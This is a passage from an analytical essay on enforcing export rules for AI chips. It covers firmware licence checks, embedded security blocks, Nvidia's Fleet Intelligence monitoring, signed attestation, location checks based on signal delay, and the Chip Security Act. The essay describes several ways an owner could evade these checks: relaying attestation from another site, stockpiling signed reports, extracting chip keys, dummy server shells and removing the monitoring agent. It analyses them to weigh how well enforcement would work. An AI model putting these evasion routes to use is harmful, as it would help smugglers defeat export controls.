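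Physical attacks have already succeeded against server processors, including two known as WireTap and Battering RAM. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay defending trusted execution environments, argues that these attacks worked because few customers had demanded strong protection. For example, Intel's SGX once protected memory against an attacker who restored old contents, but Intel removed that feature because it slowed the processor. Chip makers may therefore be able to build much stronger protection than they have so far. The argument is weaker for rules on AI chips, because the customers who would pay for the protection are the people the rules restrain.

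Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid a licence will mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Well-funded groups outside government can attack selected chips physically. States can afford laboratories that edit individual circuits, but editing thousands of chips makes little economic sense even for them. Ansari worries more that a state might insert a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run.

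He concludes that protection needs to make evasion more expensive than compliance for the first two groups, and leave evidence for inspectors if a state attacks its own chips. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Petrie likewise proposes tamper-evident packaging and unannounced visits. These remedies require access to the chips, so they are of little use once a smuggler has moved the chips to an unknown site.

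### What outsiders could inspect in Nvidia's design

Outside review can help catch both accidental flaws and tampering by insiders, but Nvidia keeps most of the relevant code closed. Even skilled outsiders like Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, could read only Nvidia's published kernel modules and attestation tools for their study, not the GPU's firmware. Nvidia also publishes no full description of the GPU's control registers.

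This limited what the researchers could conclude from their scan of those registers with confidential computing on. Most addresses returned zero, which could mean that the firewall was hiding a register or that there was nothing at that address. The researchers also couldn't determine the purpose of the 1,042 fields that still returned a value, so they called on Nvidia to explain what the fields do and why the host needs them. The test only read the registers, so it didn't show whether the host can change these settings.

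The researchers also examined six routes by which data travels between a protected virtual machine and the GPU. The route most relevant to chip rules carries commands from the kernel-mode driver to the GSP. Nvidia encrypts the commands but leaves most of the information about the queue readable. A hostile host could alter that information, which might make the GSP receive commands out of order, receive one twice or miss one. On other routes, the researchers found unprotected completion signals and delays that could reveal the size of a transfer. They couldn't determine how well the CUDA route is protected, because its software is closed-source.

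The researchers disclosed all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. None of them lets an attacker run altered firmware on the chip. But the researchers tested whether a customer's data is safe from the host, and an owner trying to escape a rule would look for different weaknesses. The queue problem is still relevant to a licensing scheme, because the scheme's firmware must work correctly even if the host repeats or withholds messages. Petrie's numbered licences already protect against repetition.

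### Chips already sold

Firmware's biggest practical advantage is that it can reach chips already in use, but their owners have to install it. A chip sold without a licence check still works with the firmware it has. Its rollback counter blocks versions older than the recorded minimum but doesn't force the owner to install a newer one.

Petrie would have governments compel the update where the law allows. Elsewhere he relies on the incentives mentioned earlier, future purchases and the warranty. To tie future purchases to the update, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could require owners to install it to keep their "presumption of approval", under which the bureau normally approves their applications to buy more chips. Petrie suggests rewarding manufacturers by letting them sell chips with the check to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

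The warranty is probably a weaker incentive for owners to accept firmware with a check than new software could be, since the warranty loses its value as the chip ages. Nvidia's kernel modules need GSP firmware from the same release, so an owner who wanted the newest driver would have to take its firmware too, including any check. But an owner whose training runs work on today's software can keep using it for years.

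Proposals in the US Congress would leave much of this problem untouched. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required chips to have a way of verifying their location before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would not have applied to a chip that stayed with its existing owner. A later amendment by Huizenga (2026) starts with a government assessment, which would also develop incentives for the industry to adopt such mechanisms. Neither amendment is law. The related Chip Security Act wouldn't mandate Petrie's scheme either. It does not require a kill switch, according to the bill text quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill.

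If existing owners refuse, the unrestricted chips slowly become a smaller share of total computing power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had the check and no old one did, the old chips would hold half the total after ten months, a quarter after 20 and about 6 percent after 40. But the amount of unrestricted computing power would not shrink until the old chips wore out. Ansari also notes that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI capability, so the old chips could become more useful to someone evading a rule.

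### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware check has a single meter and a single way to stop the chip, so an attacker who defeats either can use the whole chip without restriction. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the job over as many as 10,000 small circuits called security blocks. Each block runs its own version of the random-number exchange described earlier, in which the regulator signs a fresh request. The block verifies the reply against a public key wired into the circuit and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip gets power. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits, and at zero the block stops the piece of logic it controls.

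That piece of logic might do some of the additions or route data between areas of the chip. It must be essential to the chip's work, so that the overall calculation goes wrong if the block stops.

By the paper's estimate, the blocks would take up little chip area. A published circuit for verifying signatures uses fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 for a complete block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has a budget of $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. To unlock 10,000, it would spend $100,000 per chip, more than three times the $30,000 price assumed earlier.

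These figures come from calculations and other engineers' published components. The paper reports no prototype and no attack on a finished chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget "appears tight", because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage. The concern about measuring power is weaker for the main design, which stores only a public key and so has no secret to leak, but the concern about voltage remains. Even if each block grew tenfold, though, 10,000 of them would take up only about 5 percent of an H100, so area alone doesn't rule out the idea.

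Other parts of the design are harder to judge without building it. Engineers would have to show that no useful calculation can avoid the blocks, and fit thousands of extra circuits into a layout where signals must arrive on time. A faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's work. Licensing would also be a large operation. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences a day for each block. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day.

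The wired-in public key protects against tampering but makes some mistakes permanent. If thieves obtained the matching private key, they could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could change the public key in chips already sold. If the regulator lost every copy of the private key, those chips would permanently stop working. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, splitting control of the key and including blocks of different designs, so that one failure doesn't unlock the whole chip. The extra designs take more work to test.

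Another approach puts the check in one well-protected processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo seeking support for research, describes a secure processor in an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if it detects tampering. The enclosure would need its own power, or a mechanism that triggers when power fails, so that an attacker couldn't defeat it by disconnecting the power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explores the technical options further. All the protection can go into one boundary, but an attacker who gets through that boundary defeats the check.

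### Confidence ahead of the evidence

The flexHEG memo predicted that a concerted research effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both flexHEG and embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. O'Gara and colleagues treat cost, the time needed for large-scale use, and protection against well-resourced physical attackers as open problems.

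Ansari quotes two reports, both co-written by Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, that warn against assuming such mechanisms will work. One calls hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". The other, the RAND report on the H100's security features, says more research is needed before anyone can rely on hardware mechanisms in an adversary's possession.

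This caution matters most when a government gives something up in return for the mechanism. The House amendment of 2025 presents chip security partly as a way to allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments. If the government approved those shipments and the mechanism then failed, the chips would already be abroad. The risk is much lower if the mechanism is added to existing controls, because the government would still have roughly the protection it had before if the mechanism failed.

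Ansari argues that governments can impose hardware requirements only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last. That is a reason to fund prototypes and independent attacks on them now, before the evidence is complete, but not to relax export controls before the results are known.

### Four places for a check, compared

The next table compares the four places where a manufacturer could put the same usage limit. The times for the library and driver are rough estimates based on how quickly Nvidia has changed its drivers. The time for firmware comes from Petrie, and the time for dedicated circuits is a CNAS estimate that Ansari cites.

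| Place | Skill needed to defeat it | Cost for each additional chip | Repair after a flaw | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Ordinary programming, or installing a substitute | Almost nothing | New release, but the owner can keep the old one or avoid the library | Weeks to months |
| Kernel-mode driver | Driver programming and administrator rights | Almost nothing | New release, but the owner can keep the old one or edit the new one | Weeks to months |
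| Signed firmware | Expert search for a flaw, a stolen key, or laboratory work | Almost nothing with a flaw or key; high for physical attacks | New signed release and a higher rollback counter, if the owner installs them | Three to six months to develop; within about a year in the best case |
| Dedicated circuits | Semiconductor expertise and equipment, unless the design has a flaw or a licence key leaks | High for physical attacks; almost nothing with a shared flaw or key | Usually only in the next generation of chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread |

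Firmware is a more secure place to enforce rules than the driver, because an attacker can't get around it by editing a file on the host. It is also the only one of the four options that a manufacturer can both protect with a signature check in the chip and repair after the sale. But the effort needed to evade it is less certain than for the driver. If nobody finds a flaw, evasion may require work on every chip. Once someone finds a serious one, evasion could take little more effort per chip than editing a driver.

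Dedicated circuits should be much harder to defeat physically, but they would take years to deploy. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that research on verifying AI agreements often describes hardware as robust but stresses its long lead times. By the CNAS figures, a project started today would take five and a half to eight years to cover enough chips.

Petrie proposes starting with firmware and adding circuits in later generations of chips. Both versions would accept the same licence files, so the regulator could keep one approval process. Experience with the firmware could also reveal mistakes before engineers made them permanent in silicon. During the changeover, owners trying to evade the rules would look for the older chips.

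## What can host software still do for chip rules?

Nvidia already has a host program, *Fleet Intelligence*, that collects data about the GPUs in a server and sends it to an online service, where someone other than the server's operator could check it. The program can't slow or stop a GPU. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it. How much this helps depends on which data an owner can falsify and what the owner loses by not reporting.

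### What the program does

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an opt-in service that would help data centre operators find overheating, faulty or idle GPUs. The finished version followed in May 2026 and is free, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

Each server runs an *agent*, a small background program. The owner installs it with administrator rights and enrols the server with a token, a code that links the server to the owner's account. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says the server should appear in the owner's online inventory within about five minutes. The agent then continuously sends readings such as each GPU's workload, temperature and power use, along with the driver and operating system versions.

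The agent is read-only, so the service could alert the owner to a GPU with altered firmware but could not stop the GPU from computing. The owner can also remove the agent with one command, which is given in NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*.

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Owners can also change that code before running it, as they can with the kernel modules. The service therefore has to treat data from the agent as the owner's claim, unless the GPU has signed it.

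### Which facts does the GPU sign?

On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the GPU signs part of the report. Nvidia runs an integrity check once a day, or whenever the owner asks. The agent sends an attestation report from the GPU to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.

The next table separates what the GPU signs from what the host merely reports.

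| Fact | Who vouches for it | What a dishonest owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip | The GPU | Withhold the evidence, or extract the chip's key |
| Identity and firmware of a Hopper chip | The host | Report a different chip or version |
| Driver and operating system versions | The host | Change the text |
| Workload, temperature and power use | The host | Invent the readings |
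| Number of GPUs the owner has | The host | Leave some out |
| Location | The owner, who assigns each server to a "compute zone" | Choose the wrong zone |

Signed evidence would help against one trick that American prosecutors have described. They accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the real servers left after the inspections. An empty shell has no Nvidia key, so it couldn't pass an integrity check. But a real GPU in China could pass if a computer at the inspected site relayed the messages, because the signature identifies the chip but not its location.

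The evidence also has to be recent, which a verifier can ensure by sending a random number for the chip to sign. If the agent chose the number instead, an owner could collect a year's worth of signed reports, ship the chip abroad and submit one report each day. Nvidia's announcement doesn't cover who chooses the number.

Nvidia doesn't offer Fleet Intelligence's signed check for Hopper chips, even though Gu and colleagues showed that an H100 can produce signed reports. A regulator therefore has to rely on what the host reports for every H100 in the inventory. For other chips, Nvidia limits the check to servers with confidential computing turned off.

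A chip that nobody enrols doesn't appear in the inventory. Suppose a company buys 10,000 GPUs, enrols 8,000 and sells 2,000 to a smuggler. The dashboard shows 8,000 healthy GPUs. To notice that 2,000 are missing, an auditor needs a separate list of the chips the company received.

Nvidia may not have that list. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into systems and sell them on. Business Today reports that he said Nvidia has very little visibility beyond its direct customers. The makers and resellers would have to supply the missing records. At least one maker, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, can trace its products. After servers with Blackwell chips were reported to be in Shanghai, Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia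 tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

### Does Nvidia receive the data?

Press reports disagree about whether Nvidia can see data from Fleet Intelligence. TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, wrote that the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see whether its chips appear in forbidden regions.

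According to Nvidia's documents, the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and the signed evidence goes to Nvidia's attestation service. The cloud service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all installations, which it plans to use to predict failures.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's compliance staff can look up a named customer's chips. Nvidia describes the data as "customer managed", and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. TechCrunch's claim may be right in the narrower sense that the customer decides when to produce the records for an audit.

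A customer can download the inventory as a spreadsheet and could edit it before handing it to an auditor. The auditor would do better to get the records directly from Nvidia's service, or to request a fresh integrity check and watch the result arrive.

### The requirement for neoclouds

In a statement on 30 November, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as a way for neoclouds to prove the identity and location of their chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. Nvidia also promised to continue checking customers' sites after delivery. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the statement.

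Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia says it runs in its own DGX Cloud service. The figure doesn't show how many are Hopper chips, which can't sign their reports here.

Nvidia gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and announced no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

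At the Senate hearing three days later, Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part and said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also cited Fleet Intelligence as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling.

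Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected smuggling, had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In the autumn Huang had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of its GPUs. He told the senators that Nvidia had suspended shipments after Megaspeed didn't let it open certain boxes at one site. Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have replaced that inspection, because a GPU in a box has no power and can't sign anything.

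A signed report can't show who uses a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every signed report will correctly describe an approved chip in an approved building. New Commerce Department rules restrict this kind of remote access. A regulator needs the provider's customer records to enforce them, and an honest provider's host software could record which account used which GPUs.

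### How signal delay limits distance

A regulator can estimate a chip's location without trusting its owner by timing how fast the chip replies to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with help from Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A trusted *landmark server* at a known location sends the message, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

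If a signal travels at speed *v* and makes the round trip in time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2, because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2, or about 1,000 km, away.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours, and network equipment and the chip add delays. Every millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 100 km to the limit. A radio signal travels through air at almost 300,000 km a second, so a cautious regulator would allow for a radio link and set the limit at 1,500 km.

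An owner can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. So a rule should require the owner to produce a fast reply, and should treat a slow or missing one as a reason to investigate.

How fast the reply must be depends on the server's distance from China. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply to a server there within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China and Hainan, even with a radio link. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply over fibre within about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves very little time to compute a signature.

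The GPU has to sign its reply to the landmark server because any computer could send an unsigned one. An owner could ship the GPU to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. If the reply needs the GPU's signature on a fresh random number, the computer in Malaysia has to forward the message to China and wait, and the extra delay shows that the GPU is elsewhere. The host's software can carry these messages without being trusted, since it can only slow them down. But the landmark server must do the timing, because the host could report a false time.

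An owner who extracted the chip's key could still pass the location test by leaving a copy of the key in Malaysia. The owner could also move the chip after passing, so the regulator would have to repeat the test regularly.

Landmark servers are cheap compared with the chips. IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 would be enough, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks. Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

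Nvidia hasn't explained whether Fleet Intelligence will use this method in audits. Exame cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can indicate which country it is in. The user guide describes only the compute zones that owners assign by hand. If Nvidia times the agent's replies instead of replies signed by the GPU, the cheap computer in Malaysia would pass the check.

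### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, so the Act is likely to become law, but Congress had not passed it as of 4 December 2026.

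Huizenga's June amendment would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on suitable methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put them into force. After that, AI data-centre chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes.

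The definition of this mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical security, so a program on the host could qualify. The examples include timed replies to a landmark server, periodic audits at the customer's site and periodic "attestations". The amendment uses that word for a company's statement that it has accounted for its chips, which no chip has to sign.

Huizenga also says the Act does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip, a kill switch to disable chips remotely, or *geofencing*, which would stop chips from working outside an approved area.

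Whether Fleet Intelligence would satisfy the Act depends on what the department accepts as "reliable verification". A timed reply signed by the GPU might count, at least for Blackwell and later chips, but a compute zone that the owner selects from a menu shouldn't.

The Chip Security Act's wording became weaker between March and June. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March version, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it only as far as the department's own recommendations support it. The March version also required the final regulations to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, while the June version says they "may" include one. This duty matters because evasion will usually look like a missing or slow reply, and if nobody has to report such failures,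 an owner can simply stop answering.

Rehman adds that periodic audits do not have to be unannounced. The alleged use of dummy servers shows why this is a weakness. Rehman has no legal background and describes the post as lightly researched.

### The industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. According to Infobae, it called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first.

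Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more positive in private. He said that when he asked its representatives in technical discussions, they answered that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Other evidence also suggests that Nvidia can do it. The H100 demonstration worked, and Nvidia now requires neoclouds to use a tool that it says verifies location.

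None of this shows that a location check would work against an owner who attacks it, because the demonstration and Fleet Intelligence both involve operators who cooperate. The association's objection is therefore weak as a claim that chips can't report their location, but reasonable as a warning that nobody has tested the method at scale against smugglers. Huizenga's amendment partly answers the objection by starting with an assessment and requiring only feasible techniques. Later assessments would have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on many chips.

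### Nvidia's case against kill switches

A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected controls of this kind. It argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers, because one weakness could affect hospitals, air-traffic systems and other users all at once. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and public distrust contributed to the project's failure. Nvidia prefers optional software that the user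 controls, such as diagnostic and monitoring tools.

Chips that obey the same remote shutdown command share a weakness. Someone who stole the key for that command might be able to stop thousands of them. Splitting control of the key would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The argument is much weaker against location checks. Transformer points out that timing a chip's signed reply needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. An attacker who took over a landmark server could learn roughly where some chips are but couldn't turn them off.

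Nvidia also overstates how much its present chips differ from chips with controls that users cannot override. Its GPUs already reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed, even if the owner wants to run it. Customers accept this because it mostly protects them. A licence check would use similar technology to restrict customers, so the disagreement is largely about who may set the conditions and for what purpose.

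Optional software can't enforce a rule against an owner who wants to break it, because the owner will turn the software off. Nvidia has accepted that a voluntary tool isn't enough for foreign neoclouds, and requires them to use Fleet Intelligence. But the requirement depends on Nvidia's business relationship with them, and they can remove the software as easily as before.

Host software alone could not enforce Foster's licences. As in Petrie's scheme, the licence check and the mechanism for stopping the chip would have to be inside the chip itself.

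Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust chips with any form of tracking and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities had questioned the security of Nvidia's chips shortly before the company published its argument. A published design that reveals only an approximate distance should cause less distrust than a secret one, but some governments may object to any American check on equipment in their territory.

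### Licence terms

Nvidia can also attach conditions to its software by contract. The licence for its closed GeForce driver has barred use in data centres, apart from blockchain work. The licence binds a company that installs that driver, and a cloud provider with lawyers and auditors would probably obey it. It can't bind a buyer who uses only independent software, because it doesn't attach to the card. The ban also has no effect on chips like the H100, which Nvidia sells for data centres.

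CUDA's licence has a clause aimed at translation layers, which forbids reverse engineering the output of Nvidia's development tools to run it on another maker's chips. The clause binds developers and companies that accept the licence. On a plain reading, it is a bigger problem for ZLUDA, which translates compiled CUDA programs, than for SCALE, which starts from the developer's own source code. The clause does little to enforce a chip rule because, while it may discourage some companies from leaving Nvidia's hardware, it does not limit what they do with that hardware.

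Nvidia could add a clause to its software licence that directly supports a chip rule, for example by letting a company use CUDA only while its servers run Fleet Intelligence. The clause would work through courts and reputation. A neocloud with investors and foreign customers would have good reason to comply, and its engineers would have grounds to object if a manager told them to remove the Fleet Intelligence agent. Nvidia would still have to discover a breach and find a court willing to enforce the contract. The clause would do little to deter smugglers, who are already breaking export law.

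### Withheld updates and support

Withholding new drivers would also put pressure on an owner. The owner would miss security fixes, faster libraries and support for new chips. This would hurt a neocloud, because its customers expect current versions of CUDA, but it would do little to an AI company whose training software already works.

Withholding a driver from one owner is also hard. Nvidia distributes the same driver and firmware files to everyone with a given type of chip. Its signature shows that the firmware is genuine but doesn't restrict who can use it, so an owner can use another customer's copy. Nvidia could restrict downloads, but one leaked copy would be enough for every banned owner. If Nvidia instead made the driver check a list of approved owners, that check would run on the host and have the same weaknesses as other checks in host software.

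Personal support is easier to withhold because nobody can copy it. When a cluster of several thousand GPUs keeps failing, Nvidia's engineers may be the only people who can find the cause. Replacement parts under warranty are also easier to withhold, though support and parts both matter less as a cluster ages.

Cutting off a cloud provider's security updates could also harm its tenants, who may have done nothing wrong, because an old driver could leave their data exposed.

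### Access to the next chips

Nvidia has the most influence over companies that want to buy more chips. Before the announcement of 30 November, it had begun to require new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia has also reportedly removed half the Asian companies from its list of approved buyers, and told cloud providers to provide at least 51 percent of their computing services to customers outside China.

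If a company cares only about money and faces no other penalty, this pressure should work when *pV* is greater than *G*, where *G* is the profit from diverting some chips, *V* is the value to the company of its future supply, and *p* is the chance that Nvidia finds out and cuts it off. With invented figures of $20 million for *G* and $200 million for *V*, the company should comply if it thinks *p* is above 10 percent.

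Fleet Intelligence can raise *p*, the chance of discovery, because a chip that stops sending signed reports gives Nvidia or an auditor a reason to visit. This works only for enrolled chips, and only if somebody notices that the reports have stopped. Grunewald says that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, sends them on and then disappears. A shell company would therefore lose almost nothing in future supply even if discovery were certain, so its *V* is close to zero.

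The next table compares the levers.

| Lever | Whom it binds | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| GeForce data-centre clause | Companies that use Nvidia's closed driver on gaming cards | Users of other drivers; anyone beyond the reach of a court |
| CUDA clause on translation layers | Developers who accept CUDA's licence | Anyone who stays on Nvidia's chips or avoids Nvidia's tools |
| Withheld drivers | Owners who need new features or security fixes | Owners with working software or another source of the files |
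| Withheld support and warranty | Operators of large, fairly new clusters | Owners who can repair their own systems; buyers of smuggled chips |
| Partner status and future supply | Companies that plan to keep buying from Nvidia | Shell companies; owners who already have enough chips |

How well the threat of losing future supply works also depends on how Nvidia treats companies that comply. Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the Commerce Department's new rules in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If honest companies there expect to get no chips, whatever they report, they have less reason to keep the agent running.
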